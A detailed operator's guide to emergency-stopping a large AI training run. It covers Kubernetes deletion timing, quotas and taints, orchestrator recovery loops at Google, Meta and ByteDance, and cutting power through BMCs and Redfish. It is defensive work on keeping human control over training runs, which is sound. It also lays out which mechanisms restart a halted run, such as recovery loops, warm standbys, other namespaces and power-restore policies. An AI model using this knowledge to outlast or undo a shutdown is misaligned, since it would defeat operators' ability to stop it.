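Deleting the pods directly with `--grace-period=1` gives each one second to exit, even if a longer grace period has already begun. Unless the operator suspends or deletes the Job first, its controller will replace the pods. Using `--grace-period=1` when deleting the Job doesn't shorten the pods' grace period, because the garbage collector deletes the pods with its own requests, which use the developer's setting.

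The override works only if the person on duty knows about it. To avoid relying on that, administrators can have a webhook reject any pod whose grace period exceeds a set limit, such as five minutes. Each pod's record includes its grace period, so they can also check existing runs in advance.

### Force deletion and unreachable nodes

An operator in a hurry can force the deletion with `--grace-period=0 --force`. The API server then removes the pod's record immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that anything has stopped. If the node is working normally, its kubelet begins cleaning up at once, though the pod still gets a short grace period. If the kubelet can't be reached, no cleanup happens on the node, and the processes "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely", according to the Kubernetes manual.

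Force deletion thus hides the nodes the operator most needs to find. After an ordinary deletion, a pod on an unreachable node stays in the Terminating state, so the operator can find the node by listing the run's remaining pods. After a force deletion, that list is empty even if some nodes are still running the job. A grace period of one second is nearly as fast as force deletion and keeps the list accurate.

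Without any action by the operator, Kubernetes takes about six minutes to give up on a node. Each kubelet renews a small record called a Lease every 10 seconds, as Kubernetes' *Node Status* describes. If the renewals stop, events follow this timetable with default settings:

| Time since the control plane last heard from the node | What the control plane does |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | Marks the node's condition as "Unknown" and adds an `unreachable` taint |
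| 350 seconds | Marks the node's pods for deletion, so that they appear as "Terminating" |

A taint is a mark on a node that repels pods, and a toleration is a setting that lets a pod ignore it. According to Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations*, Kubernetes automatically gives pods a 300-second toleration for the `unreachable` taint. This delay accounts for the gap between the two rows. Developers can set a longer toleration, or one without a limit. The control plane checks nodes every 5 seconds, so each listed time can be slightly later.

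The wait is much longer if many nodes lose contact at once. In version 1.36, the control plane starts this process for only one node every 10 seconds by default. If 400 of the example cluster's nodes lost contact together, the last would receive its taint more than an hour later. If more than 55% of the nodes were unreachable, the rate would drop to one node every 100 seconds. These limits keep a network fault from causing mass evictions, but they make automatic eviction too slow to be a useful way of stopping a run.

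Marking a pod for deletion doesn't end its processes while the node is disconnected, because the kubelet receives the deletion request only when the node reconnects. If the kubelet has crashed, the containers usually keep running, so the operator has to count the node as a straggler, like a down node in Slurm.

Meanwhile, the Job controller may already have replaced the pod. If an operator halts a run by cutting power to one node, Kubernetes will therefore try to start a new pod on a spare node about six minutes later. Slurm may similarly requeue a job after about seven minutes.

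Other records can be equally misleading. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* says that Kubernetes sets pods on a lost node to "Failed". It does this even though no kubelet has reported that they ended. Deleting the node's record from the cluster has much the same effect as force deletion, because a cleanup program then removes the records of the node's pods.

The safe procedure is to switch the node off first and correct the records afterwards. An operator can do this through the BMC, check that the power is off, and then add the out-of-service taint:

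`kubectl taint nodes node0017 node.kubernetes.io/out-of-service=nodeshutdown:NoExecute`

Adding the out-of-service taint to a node force-deletes its pods and detaches their storage volumes. Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns* instructs operators to verify first that the node is off and not just restarting. If the node is still running, its processes may write to a volume that another node has started using, which can corrupt the data, including any checkpoints. The taint is meant to let pods recover quickly on another node, so an operator who wants the run to stay stopped should suspend or delete the Job before adding it. Someone has to remove the taint by hand once the node is back in service.

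### How fast 4,096 deletions go out

Slurm spreads a cancellation through a tree, so every node receives it within seconds. Kubernetes' garbage collector and Job controller request the deletion of each pod separately, and they limit their request rates to avoid overloading the API server. The default limits in version 1.36 are 20 requests a second, with bursts of up to 30, according to Kubernetes.

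At 20 deletions a second, deleting 4,096 pods takes about 205 seconds (4,096 ÷ 20). The initial burst saves only a second or two. The garbage collector has to look up each pod before deleting it, but its developers doubled its request allowance to compensate. By default it has 20 workers, which don't limit the rate as long as each deletion takes less than a second.

The last pod then has its own 30-second grace period, so the example run takes about four minutes (235 seconds) to terminate. With one pod per accelerator, the run would have 32,768 pods, and the requests alone would take 27 minutes.

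Confirmation can take even longer when an operator suspends the Job, because each pod carries a finalizer that the Job controller uses for counting, and removing it takes another request. With two requests per pod under the same limit, the last pod record might not disappear for about 410 seconds, although the processes would have ended well before that. Instead of waiting for the records to disappear, an operator can watch for pods on reachable nodes to change to "Failed" or "Succeeded", which the kubelet reports as soon as their processes end.

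A synchronous run should halt within about a minute, soon after the first pods end. Generation workers could keep sending commands to sandboxes for more than three minutes, until the deletion reaches their pods. The sequence in which pods are deleted therefore matters if the run is being stopped because of those workers.

Because the SIGTERM signals are spread over 205 seconds, the job also cannot save a final checkpoint that needs every rank. Only about 630 of the 4,096 pods have received SIGTERM when the first pods receive SIGKILL. A developer who relies on SIGTERM to save the model therefore needs a grace period well over 205 seconds, which also lets any rank that hangs during an emergency stop keep running for that long. It is better to save the checkpoint with a separate command before deleting the job.

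The request limit is a setting that operators can raise, and cloud companies have published tests of Kubernetes clusters far larger than 4,096 nodes. Huawei Cloud's Kubernetes service allows controllers 200 requests a second by default on clusters of 1,000 nodes or more, which would cut the 205 seconds to about 20. Huawei Cloud warns in its documentation that setting the limit too high can overload the API server.

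A bulk deletion avoids the controllers' limits. A single API request can delete every pod with a given label, and the API server works through the pods with one worker by default. If we assume each deletion takes 10 milliseconds, deleting all 4,096 pods would take about 41 seconds. The command `kubectl delete pods --selector` instead looks up the matching pods and sends a separate request for each, so a fast emergency stop needs a script that sends the bulk request directly.

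### Blocking new pods first

Bulk deletion removes only the pods, so any controller above them will try to create more. The operator can prevent this without working out which tool built the run, by setting a quota of zero on new pods:

`kubectl create quota stop-order --hard=pods=0 --namespace=train`

The `train` namespace, a section of the cluster with its own objects and permissions, holds the run. The quota makes the API server reject new pods, so the controllers repeatedly fail to create them, but it doesn't affect existing pods. The operator can then delete all the run's pods in bulk with a one-second grace period, and suspend or delete the top object afterwards. This order is faster than starting with the Job because it doesn't wait for the garbage collector.

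Administrators can also taint the nodes. A `NoSchedule` taint keeps the scheduler from placing new pods on a node, while `NoExecute` also evicts pods that are already running. Neither works on pods with a matching toleration, and a developer can give a pod a toleration for every taint. A pod whose spec names a node bypasses the scheduler and so avoids `NoSchedule` too, but the quota still blocks it.

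The quota covers only one namespace, so if a learner and its generation workers run in different namespaces, each namespace needs its own quota. A developer who can create pods in a third namespace could restart the whole run there, on the same nodes, unless the operator has blocked that namespace too.

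## How do in-house orchestrators stop a run, and why might it restart?

Several of the companies with the largest clusters wrote their own orchestrators, programs that do a scheduler's work and also repair runs after a failure. Google, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance have published papers on theirs, and OpenAI has written about its Kubernetes clusters. These accounts are mostly about keeping runs going, but the mechanisms that do this can also restart a run that an operator meant to stop.

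### Killing and evicting at Google

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, the orchestrator Google had by then used for more than a decade. Borg divides machines into cells, typically of about 10,000 machines each. Each cell has a central controller, the Borgmaster, and an agent on every machine, the Borglet, which starts and stops tasks. A job consists of many tasks that run the same program.

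A user stops a job by sending a kill request to the Borgmaster, and administrators can delete any job in the cell. The Borgmaster contacts each Borglet every few seconds to collect its status and send it any pending commands. In 2015, 95% of these contacts came less than 10 seconds apart, so most machines would have received a kill command within 10 seconds. On the example cluster, about 200 of the 4,096 nodes might have received it later.

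Borg marks a killed job as dead until someone submits it again, but it puts an evicted task back in the queue and looks for another machine to run it on. Borg evicts tasks when a machine fails, needs maintenance or has to make room for a more important job. Making room in this way is called preemption, which "causes task to restart on new machine", according to Tucker's *Task migration at Google using CRIU* (2018). The median time to start a task in 2015 was about 25 seconds, so an operator who evicts a run may see it running elsewhere within a minute.

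A task can be set to receive a SIGTERM before it is preempted with SIGKILL. Verma and colleagues report that this notice arrived only about 80% of the time and could be shorter than requested. A training program that saved its checkpoint only on SIGTERM would have lost work in about one in five preemptions.

Borg still managed Google's training clusters in 2024, according to *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah et al., 2024), a paper on supercomputers built from 4,096 TPUv4 accelerators. When monitoring software finds a fault, Borg notifies the affected job so that it can save a checkpoint if possible. Borg then evicts the job, queues it for rescheduling and keeps other work off the faulty machines. The job later resumes from its latest checkpoint.

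A network library inside each job also alerts Borg if an accelerator reports an error or a link between accelerators fails. Cutting those links would halt a synchronous run but would prompt Borg to restart the run.

Google's Pathways is another software layer that coordinates training across groups of accelerators. *Pathways* (2022) describes a central resource manager that assigns accelerators to programs and can add or remove hardware while the system is running. In the version that Google sells to cloud customers, Kubernetes typically sends a notice to a pod before preempting it. According to Google Cloud's *Resilient training with Pathways*, the software handles these notices by default, so a run suspended this way can resume without special code from the developer.

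### Global queues at Meta and Microsoft

Meta's training scheduler, MAST, has three levels (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, *MAST*, 2024). A global scheduler keeps one queue for all regions, and regional schedulers choose the machines. Below them, a cluster manager called Twine starts and stops the containers.

A regional scheduler has Twine preempt a running workload to make room for a more important one. Meta saves a checkpoint first, so the workload can continue later. In 2024, Meta preempted each workload once on average, which led to about 100,000 scheduling attempts a day.

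A preempted workload can resume in a different region if its training data is available there. Over 30 days, about 30% of Meta's workloads ran in more than one region. Emptying a cluster, or even a whole region, therefore doesn't keep a run from restarting. Killing its containers through Twine may not prevent a restart either, because Twine restarts a workload on a replacement when a machine fails. To keep the run stopped, the operator has to withdraw the workload from MAST.

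Microsoft's system, described in *Singularity* (2022), can move jobs even more widely, to spare capacity anywhere in the company's worldwide fleet. It can preempt or resize jobs without changes to their code, and developers don't have to think about checkpoints. Choudhury and colleagues write that the paper doesn't disclose how the scheduling works, so it's unclear which component orders a preemption or how much notice a job gets.

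### Controllers at ByteDance and OpenAI

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, trains models on a modified version of Kubernetes. In the system that *MegaScale* (2024) describes, a central driver starts an executor on each node, and the executor starts the training processes. A small program on the node sends the driver regular heartbeats, messages showing that it is still working. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, or a process looks abnormal, the driver starts recovery. Kubernetes then evicts the faulty nodes and replaces each with a healthy one.

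A newer system, ByteRobust, has a controller outside the training job and an agent inside each pod. When monitoring clearly identifies a broken machine, the controller immediately stops all the run's processes and evicts that machine (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). The processes don't need time for a final checkpoint, because ByteRobust can save one at every step, with copies on other machines. On such a system, a run that is killed abruptly should lose only a step or two of work.

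OpenAI's published accounts are older, and its present arrangements may be quite different. *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) reports that OpenAI still ran its largest workloads outside Kubernetes, on cloud machines it managed directly. A later post, *Scaling Kubernetes to 7500 nodes*, states that if any pod in one of its biggest jobs dies, the whole job halts and must restart from its last checkpoint. A stop on these clusters would follow the usual Kubernetes sequence, with the pod's own grace period.

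### The recovery loop

Large training runs fail too often for people to restart them by hand. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. Wan and colleagues cite an average of one interruption every 2.78 hours for that run, which comes to about 466 in total. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) reports that hardware caused more than 70% of them.

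At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would have about 17 interruptions a day, nearly twice as many as Meta's more recent figures imply. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that a system of one million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes.

A typical recovery loop goes through these steps:

1. **The software detects a fault.** A process has exited with an error, a heartbeat is missing, or a hardware check has failed.
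2. **It kills the surviving processes.** They still occupy the accelerators.
3. **It replaces the faulty nodes.** Spare nodes take their place, and the software blocks the faulty ones from rejoining.
4. **It starts the ranks again and loads a checkpoint.** Each rank gets back its part of the model.
5. **The run resumes.** The ranks form a new group and repeat any steps since the checkpoint.

ByteRobust detects a fault in the operating system's kernel within 2 seconds, a missing GPU within 10 and a crashed network card within 30. Without these checks, ByteDance would have to wait about 10 minutes for a collective operation to time out.

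PyTorch's elastic launcher, `torchrun`, has a simpler recovery loop. It runs an agent on each node to start and monitor the ranks. If one rank exits with an error, the agents stop the others, form a new group and restart all the ranks. The training program has to load the checkpoint itself. Developers set the number of allowed restarts with `--max-restarts`, which is zero by default.

Developers can also specify a minimum and maximum number of nodes. If a developer allows 4,000 to 4,096 nodes, the run can restart after losing 96 of them, so killing a few dozen may only make the run smaller. To stop the run at this level, the operator has to signal the agents on all the nodes, since killing a rank prompts a restart. Even then, a batch script or a Kubernetes controller may launch `torchrun` again.

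### Hot spares

Getting replacement nodes ready is often the slowest part of a recovery. Developers can avoid this delay with hot spares, which are standby nodes already running the necessary software.

ByteDance calls its spares warm standbys. Each one checks its hardware, installs the software and waits in a low-power state. Its processes have already started but are held at a barrier in the code, where they poll the controller for a signal to join. ByteDance keeps enough standbys to cover the simultaneous failures it expects in 99% of cases, which was four for a run on 1,024 machines. With the same failure rate per machine, the example cluster would need 10 or 11.

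Zu and colleagues describe Google's 2024 plan to bring in a standby cube, a block of 64 TPUs, after a fault and move the run's state directly onto it without writing a checkpoint to storage. Some of Google's software can already recover a run without a full teardown and keep training even if some TPUs never return, according to the company's article on elastic training, *What happens when one machine dies*.

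### Restart times and missing stop times

Wan and colleagues timed two ways of restarting a run after a change to its code. In a requeue, the software kills the whole job and allocates all its machines again. In a hot update, it keeps the pods and restarts only the training processes inside them. The times run from the request for an update until the job resumes:

| GPUs | Requeue | Hot update |
|---|---|---|
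| 2,048 | 454 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 4,096 | 545 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 8,192 | 635 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 16,384 | 768 seconds | 65 seconds |

The time a hot update took also grew more slowly with the number of GPUs. Going from 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs added 314 seconds to a requeue but only 19 seconds to a hot update.

Meta's published times are for starting a workload. Choudhury and colleagues report that acquiring and setting up its containers took 150 seconds at the median and 449 seconds at the 99th percentile. For the largest language-model jobs, the whole process could take 10 minutes or more.

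None of the operators in these papers gives a separate stop time. Meta comes closest by including preemption in its figures for how long a workload waits to start. Choudhury and colleagues call preemption a major part of that delay but don't say how many seconds it takes. Zu and colleagues report how often Google's hardware fails and how available its clusters are, but not how long an eviction takes.

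ByteDance's hot updates give a rough upper limit on stopping time. The old processes had to release the GPUs before new ones could use them, so stopping the old processes on 1,024 machines must have taken less than 65 seconds. However, that figure comes from only five planned code changes. An emergency stop may involve hung processes or failing storage, and the operator would also have to confirm that the processes had stopped on every node.

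### Hold restarts, then kill

When an operator kills a process, the recovery loop receives much the same signals as it does after a crash: an exit code and a rank that no longer responds. If the loop is still active, it will restart the run, so the operator has to block restarts before killing any processes.

Suppose the example cluster has a recovery loop that can restart all 32,768 ranks in place in 75 seconds, slightly longer than ByteDance needed for half as many GPUs. An operator logs in to the nodes with a script and kills the ranks first:

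| Time | What the operator does | What the recovery software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sends SIGKILL to all the ranks | Nothing yet |
| 10 seconds | Finds no ranks running and reports that the run has ended | Records a crash and begins a restart |
| 75 seconds | Looks up how to block restarts | Finishes the restart, and training resumes |
| 120 seconds | Blocks further restarts | Leaves the running ranks alone |

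The operator's report was correct at 10 seconds, but by 75 seconds the run had restarted, and the block came too late to affect it. If nobody checks again, the run will complete about 180 steps in the next hour, at 20 seconds a step.

In the right order, the operator blocks restarts, checks that the block has taken effect, and then kills the run. If the first two steps take 15 seconds, the ranks have exited by 25 seconds. The recovery software still records a crash, but it can't restart the run. The run trains for 15 seconds longer than if the operator had killed it first, which is less than one step.

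Those 15 seconds could matter if the model is attacking another company's systems. In that case, the operator can freeze the ranks and any generation workers with SIGSTOP, block restarts, and then kill the frozen processes. A frozen process hasn't exited, so `torchrun` has no failed rank to replace. More elaborate software would eventually detect the stall. ByteRobust, for example, checks for 10 minutes without network traffic between the GPUs, though low GPU activity can also trigger its analysis. The operator would probably have at least a minute before that happens, but should test this beforehand. The operator still has to stop the sandboxes separately.

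### Where to block restarts

Blocking the scheduler may not be enough to keep a run stopped. The previous section recommended a Kubernetes quota of zero, which keeps controllers from creating new pods. ByteRobust's hot update doesn't need new pods because it restarts the processes in existing ones, and its warm standbys are pods that already exist. Neither a quota of zero nor draining the nodes would stop these. The operator has to turn off recovery in ByteRobust's controller, or delete the whole job together with its standbys.

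Budget limits are no more reliable on systems like Borg and MAST. Borg gives every user unlimited quota at the lowest priority, so a user whose other quota has run out can still submit jobs. Meta likewise lets teams that have exceeded their quotas run workloads at the lowest priority. Such a job may wait a long time for free accelerators, but stopping a 32,768-accelerator run frees that many at once.

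An operator might also try to stop a run by changing its code so that the program exits. However, if ByteRobust finds a programming error in the logs, or a restart fails repeatedly, it returns to an earlier version of the code and tries again. If the deliberate exit looked like a bug, ByteRobust could therefore remove the operator's change and resume training.

Killing the controller is a poor substitute for turning off recovery, because operators usually run several copies of it and another can take over. Google ran five copies of each Borgmaster in 2015, and a new one typically took charge in about 10 seconds, or up to a minute in a large cell. The training processes keep running during the changeover.

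A job can also be controlled by another program that submits new jobs. Verma and colleagues mention that many of Google's software frameworks had such controllers. After killing a job on such a system, the operator has to watch for a new job that has a different name but runs the same program from the same checkpoint.

In-house orchestrators are normally built to restart a stopped run, because engineers often stop training only to make a change and then resume. At ByteDance, engineers deliberately interrupted training 9,582 times over three months to change code or data, which made up 17.3% of all the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted. An emergency stop therefore needs a separate command that makes the software wait for authorisation before restarting.

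### Runs at several sites

Different schedulers may control parts of a run that spans several buildings. A Borg job runs in only one cell, and a cell normally occupies a single building. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model on TPU clusters in several data centres, according to HackerNoon's *Gemini*, a repost of part of Google's technical report. If each cell had its own job, an operator would have had to stop several jobs to end the run.

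MAST had similar limits in 2024. It kept each workload within one region and couldn't spread a single job over several clusters, although a workload could contain several jobs. Its largest regional scheduler managed about 20,000 GPUs, too few for the example run. Meta has since trained on more GPUs than that, across several buildings, so its setup has probably changed.

Suppose the example run uses 2,048 nodes at each of two sites, and each site has its own scheduler and recovery loop. An operator blocks restarts at site A and kills the ranks there. If the run is fully synchronous, training at site B halts within about 20 seconds, but its processes remain. The recovery loop at site B then detects that half the run is missing. Depending on its settings, it may keep trying to reconnect, look for replacement nodes or restart the run on site B's 2,048 nodes. If the developer built the run from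 independent replicas, training at site B may not halt.

The operator should therefore block restarts at both sites before killing anything at either. If different companies run the sites, as with a developer's own data centre and a rented cloud cluster, the operator needs permission to block restarts on both systems. An administrator at one site may be an ordinary user at the other, able to cancel the job but not to prevent someone else from resubmitting it.

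Cutting the network between the sites is an unsafe way to stop a run. When a Borgmaster loses contact with a machine, it marks the machine as down and reschedules its tasks elsewhere, but the original tasks keep running until contact returns and Borg kills the duplicates. Similarly, a disconnected site could keep running its part of the run while the other site starts a replacement, and the operator couldn't send the disconnected site a stop order over the cut link. Each site needs someone who can give the order locally, or a second connection that doesn't depend on the network carrying the training traffic.

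## How does a baseboard management controller switch off a node?

An operator switches off a node by sending a request to its baseboard management controller (BMC) over the management network. The BMC then cuts the node's main power. Nearly every data-centre server has a BMC, which administrators also use to monitor the server remotely. Because the BMC doesn't need the node's operating system, this method works even when SIGKILL has failed or the node agent has stopped responding.

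### A second computer on the board

A BMC has its own processor, memory and firmware (the software stored on the board), and usually its own network port. It often runs a small version of Linux, separate from the server's operating system. It uses standby power, a low-power supply available whenever the server has electricity, even if the server is off.

The BMC also controls the circuit that turns the server's main power on and off. When this circuit cuts the power, the processors, accelerators and memory all stop.

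Nvidia's *Hardware*, a guide to its GB200 system, describes a machine built as a whole rack. The rack holds 18 compute trays, each a node with two ordinary processors and four GPUs. Each tray's BMC has a 1-gigabit network port, separate from the 400-gigabit ports that carry the training traffic. Switches at the top of the rack connect the BMCs to the management network. A cluster of 32,768 GPUs would need 8,192 of these trays, so its operator would have to switch off twice as many nodes as in the example cluster.

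Nvidia's restart instructions, *Rack Reboot Sequence*, show that the BMCs run independently of the nodes. After an operator restores power to a rack, the BMCs start within about two minutes, and the operator then uses them to switch on the compute nodes.

### IPMI and Redfish

Operators communicate with BMCs through two main protocols. The older one is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which Intel and other manufacturers introduced in 1998. It uses short binary messages, which administrators usually send with a command-line tool. For example, the command `ipmitool chassis power off` switches off a server.

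Redfish, its successor, dates from 2015 and uses the same kind of requests as a web service. The industry association DMTF published it for large sites with many simple servers of different makes. Redfish at first covered only servers, but DMTF's *DSP0266 1.19.0*, a version of the specification, extends it to most data-centre IT equipment. Lenovo's *POST*, a reference page for its own servers, shows that the power requests are nearly the same across manufacturers. The address within the BMC differs slightly, so a script for a mixed cluster has to look it up for each model.

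Many BMCs support both protocols, but Nvidia's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* recommends turning IPMI off for security if nobody needs it. An emergency script that relies on IPMI would then fail on every tray. Whoever turns IPMI off may not know about the script, so operators should test it again after any change to the BMCs' settings.

### One request to a GB200 tray

To switch off a GB200 tray, the operator sends this request to its BMC, along with a username and password:

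`POST /redfish/v1/Systems/System_0/Actions/ComputerSystem.Reset`

`{"ResetType": "ForceOff"}`

The first line identifies the host computer, `System_0`, and the action. The second specifies the type of reset. The action is called a reset even when the node is meant to stay off, and some of the other types would start it again. HPE's *Computersystem resource definitions of iLO 6 v1.69*, the reference for one manufacturer's BMCs, defines them as follows:

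| Reset type | What the BMC does | The node afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GracefulShutdown` | Asks the operating system to shut down | Off, if the operating system complies |
| `ForceOff` | Cuts the main power immediately | Off |
| `GracefulRestart`, `ForceRestart`, `PowerCycle` | Restarts the node, with or without a clean shutdown | Running again |
| `PushPowerButton` | Imitates a press of the physical button | Depends on whether it was on, and on its settings |
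| `Nmi` | Sends a diagnostic interrupt to the processor | Typically halted, with the power still on |
| `On`, `ForceOn` | Switches the node on | Running |

`GracefulShutdown` lets the operating system end its programs and finish writing to disk, so it depends on the same software that may already have failed to stop the run. A node with a hung kernel may not respond to the request, and a process that survived SIGKILL can also delay the shutdown. HPE notes that the result depends on the operating system and recommends running the shutdown command from within it instead.

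`ForceOff` doesn't involve the operating system, so it is the right choice for stragglers. It is also safe to send twice, because a node that is already off stays off. Repeating `PushPowerButton` could switch the node back on.

### Confirming that the power is off

A successful reply to the request doesn't prove that the node is off. The IPMI specification lets a BMC reply to a power-off command before the power has gone off, according to Arch Linux's *ipmipower(8)*, the manual for a tool that sends these commands. A Debian manual page similarly warns that a machine may accept the command and switch off later. If an operator checks in between, the machine still reports that it is on.

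With Redfish, the operator confirms the result by sending a GET request for `/redfish/v1/Systems/System_0` and reading the `PowerState` field. HPE's BMCs can report `On`, `Off`, `PoweringOn`, `PoweringOff`, `Reset` or `Unknown`, or give no value. Only `Off` confirms that the node has stopped. If the BMC doesn't reply, the node counts as a straggler.

A reading of `Off` applies only to that moment. HPE's BMCs also count the total minutes a server has been on. An operator can record this number after the stop and check it again a week later. If it has risen by 300, someone ran the node for five hours during that week, even if it is off again now.

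These readings all come from the BMC, so they could be wrong if the BMC is faulty. The rack's power meter provides a separate check. A GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts, which is at most 6.7 kilowatts for each of its 18 compute trays (120 ÷ 18). If one tray is still training at full load after the others have stopped, its power use should be visible on the meter. An idle tray would be harder to detect this way.

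### What stays on

Forcing off all 18 compute trays leaves much of the rack running. The BMCs still have standby power. The power shelves, which convert the building's supply to about 50 volts for the trays, also stay on, as do the management switches and the liquid cooling.

The rack's nine switch trays, which link the GPUs to one another, keep running too. They have their own processors and operating system. Nvidia's warm restart procedure uses this separation. An operator switches off the compute trays through their BMCs, restarts a service on a switch tray, and then switches the compute trays on again.

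The switch trays have no GPUs, so they can't continue the training run. Each compute tray also contains two BlueField cards, which are network cards with their own processors, operating systems and BMCs. The server's design determines whether the cards lose power with the host, so an operator who needs every processor off should check them separately.

To shut down the rest of the rack, the operator should switch off the compute trays first, then the switch trays and finally the power shelves. Nvidia's *Rack-Level Administration* gives a sample sequence in this order, in which each group must be off before the next is switched off. Switching off the shelves first would also cut power to the BMCs, so the operator could no longer use them to check whether the nodes were off.

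### What is lost

With `ForceOff`, as with SIGKILL, the run loses its work since the last checkpoint. `ForceOff` also erases the node's ordinary memory. Systems such as ByteDance's ByteRobust keep copies of recent checkpoints on other machines. If those copies are only in memory, they protect against losing a few nodes but not against an operator switching off the whole cluster. The run then has to return to the last checkpoint in permanent storage, which may be much older.

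A power cut can also damage files. Linux holds recently written data in memory before sending it to disk, and a power cut discards whatever has not yet been sent. Modern file systems can usually repair their own structure afterwards, but a checkpoint that a rank was writing at the time may be incomplete. The list of nodes to switch off should contain only the run's nodes, so that the file servers stay on and can finish writing the data they have received.

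Data already written to a node's own drives survives a power-off. A GB200 tray has four drives for cached data, which hold about 15 terabytes in total. If the developer keeps checkpoints there, nobody can read them over the network while the tray is off, but someone in the building could remove the drives and copy the weights.

Some evidence of what a model or its tools were doing when the operator stopped them exists only in memory. If there is time, the operator can freeze the processes with SIGSTOP and copy what investigators may need before cutting the power. If the node's operating system has hung, `Nmi` may help, because administrators can set Linux to save a copy of the kernel's memory when it receives this interrupt.

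### How a node can come back

`ForceOff` doesn't lock a node. One way it can start again is through the power-restore policy, a BMC setting for what happens when electricity returns after a power cut. Nvidia's trays have three options:

| Policy | If the node was running when the electricity failed | If an operator had already forced it off |
|---|---|---|
| `AlwaysOff` | Stays off | Stays off |
| `LastState` | Starts | Stays off |
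| `AlwaysOn` | Starts | Starts |

If an operator stops a run by opening a circuit breaker, all the nodes on that circuit will boot when someone closes it again, under either `LastState` or `AlwaysOn`. The operator can prevent this by setting the policy to `AlwaysOff` before cutting the power, which takes one more Redfish request per node. HPE's servers have the same three options under different names. They can also add a random delay of up to 120 seconds before starting, so an operator who checks too early may miss some nodes that come back.

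HPE also has a setting that switches a server on after its BMC resets. Administrators often reset a BMC that isn't responding properly, and if this setting is on, the reset could start a node that was meant to stay off.

Management software can also start nodes. Metal3, an add-on that lets Kubernetes manage physical servers, records whether each server should be on and changes the power to match. If an operator forces a server off through its BMC without changing the record, Metal3 is likely to switch it back on, just as Kubernetes can replace a deleted pod if its Job still exists.

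Nvidia Infra Controller (NICo) is open-source software that manages physical servers for cloud companies, among others (Nvidia's *NICo*). One of its design principles is that new machines should become ready for use without human intervention (*Overview*). It also attempts to reboot machines automatically when they get stuck in some states (Nvidia's *FAQs*). Operators need to know which states trigger these reboots, and how to turn the reboots off, before they rely on a power-off to last.

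Anyone with a suitable BMC account can send an `On` request. Nvidia's BMCs have three roles: Administrator, Operator and ReadOnly. None of them lets a person switch nodes off but not on, because Redfish treats both as the same action. A site that wants to separate the two permissions has to keep the BMC passwords in a separate service, which accepts power-off requests from the people on duty but requires further approval to switch nodes on.

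The ReadOnly role would suit an outside inspector, who could check the power state but not change it. Changing the other accounts' passwords after a stop also helps keep the nodes off, but a factory reset of a GB200 tray's BMC restores the username and password to `admin`. Someone in the data hall could also turn a server back on by pressing its power button.

Nvidia tells operators to wait five minutes after switching on compute nodes before checking that they are reachable. If the nodes are still on, recovery software can restart a run in about a minute, so cutting the power gives an operator more time to notice and prevent a restart. Operators should also drain the nodes in the scheduler, since otherwise the nodes may receive new work soon after they boot.

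### Sending the request to thousands of BMCs

Each BMC has its own network address, so an operator needs a list that matches the run's nodes to their BMCs. The list has to be available when the cluster's usual systems are down, and an error in it could lead the operator to switch off nodes running someone else's work.

PowerMan is a tool that controls the power of many machines with one command. Andrew Uselton first wrote it for Linux clusters at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to Debian's *powermand(8)*. An administrator could switch off the example cluster with `powerman --off node[0001-4096]`. PowerMan then contacts the BMCs through other programs, such as `ipmipower` from the FreeIPMI toolkit.

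By default, `ipmipower` may report success before a node is off. With the option `--wait-until-off`, it keeps querying the BMC and returns only when the power is off. Debian's manual recommends this option with PowerMan. In an emergency stop, the option makes a separate round of checks unnecessary, but the command takes longer to finish.

Ansible, a general tool for administering many machines, can send the Redfish request instead. By default it works on five machines at a time, so an operator with thousands of nodes has to raise that limit. Ansible's *community.general.redfish_command module* waits up to 60 seconds by default for a BMC to respond, compared with 10 seconds before version 9.0.0. The longer wait helps with slow BMCs during routine work, but in an emergency each dead BMC can occupy one of Ansible's parallel slots for a minute. Trying every node with a short timeout first, then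 retrying those that failed, would reach the working BMCs sooner.

Redfish handles groups of servers through aggregation, in which the operator sends a single reset request to a management service that represents many servers. DMTF defines two settings for this request: `BatchSize`, the number of servers to reset at once, and `DelayBetweenBatchesInSeconds`. For a group of 512 nodes, with a batch size of 64 and a delay of 5 seconds, the service resets eight batches and starts the last one 35 seconds after the first.

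Switching servers on in batches prevents a surge in power demand. Switching them off in batches can also soften the sudden drop in demand when a cluster stops, a drop that can cause problems for the power supply. But an operator who copies the batch settings from a start-up script may stop the cluster much more slowly than necessary, so the emergency request needs its own settings.

Manufacturers also sell management software for whole clusters. Nvidia's Base Command Manager controls power to compute and switch trays, and another product, Mission Control, coordinates these operations (Nvidia's *System Control and Configuration*). HPE's Power Control Service does similar work on its Cray supercomputers.

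With NICo, an operator can switch off selected racks or every rack at a site by sending one request with the power state `forceoff`. The request can identify a rack by its position in the building, such as A12, so the operator doesn't have to look up thousands of addresses. But the request creates a background task, which someone with access can cancel before it finishes. NICo acknowledges a restart request with the code 202, which means only that it has accepted the request, and the machine's listed status may not change during the restart. Nvidia's *Rebooting a machine* therefore tells operators to confirm the restart by monitoring the host or its BMC, and the same check makes sense after a power-off.

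### When a BMC doesn't respond

Among thousands of BMCs, a few are likely to have failed or lost their network connection. If a node can't be switched off remotely, someone can go to it and hold down its power button. In its troubleshooting instructions, Lenovo tells administrators to hold the button for five seconds and to disconnect the power cord if that doesn't work.

The next step up is to cut the power outside the server. In ordinary racks, servers plug into a power distribution unit, and some of these units can switch off individual sockets remotely. A GB200 rack doesn't have a separate socket for each tray. Its power shelves feed all the trays through a shared metal bar, so cutting power to one unresponsive tray this way also shuts down the other 17 compute trays and the switch trays.

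The operator has to switch off all eight power shelves in a GB200 rack. Each shelf can supply 33 kilowatts, so four can supply 132 kilowatts, slightly more than the rack needs. The rack could therefore keep training with the other four switched off. This redundancy protects the rack from a failed shelf or the loss of one electricity feed, but it also means that opening a single breaker may not stop the training.

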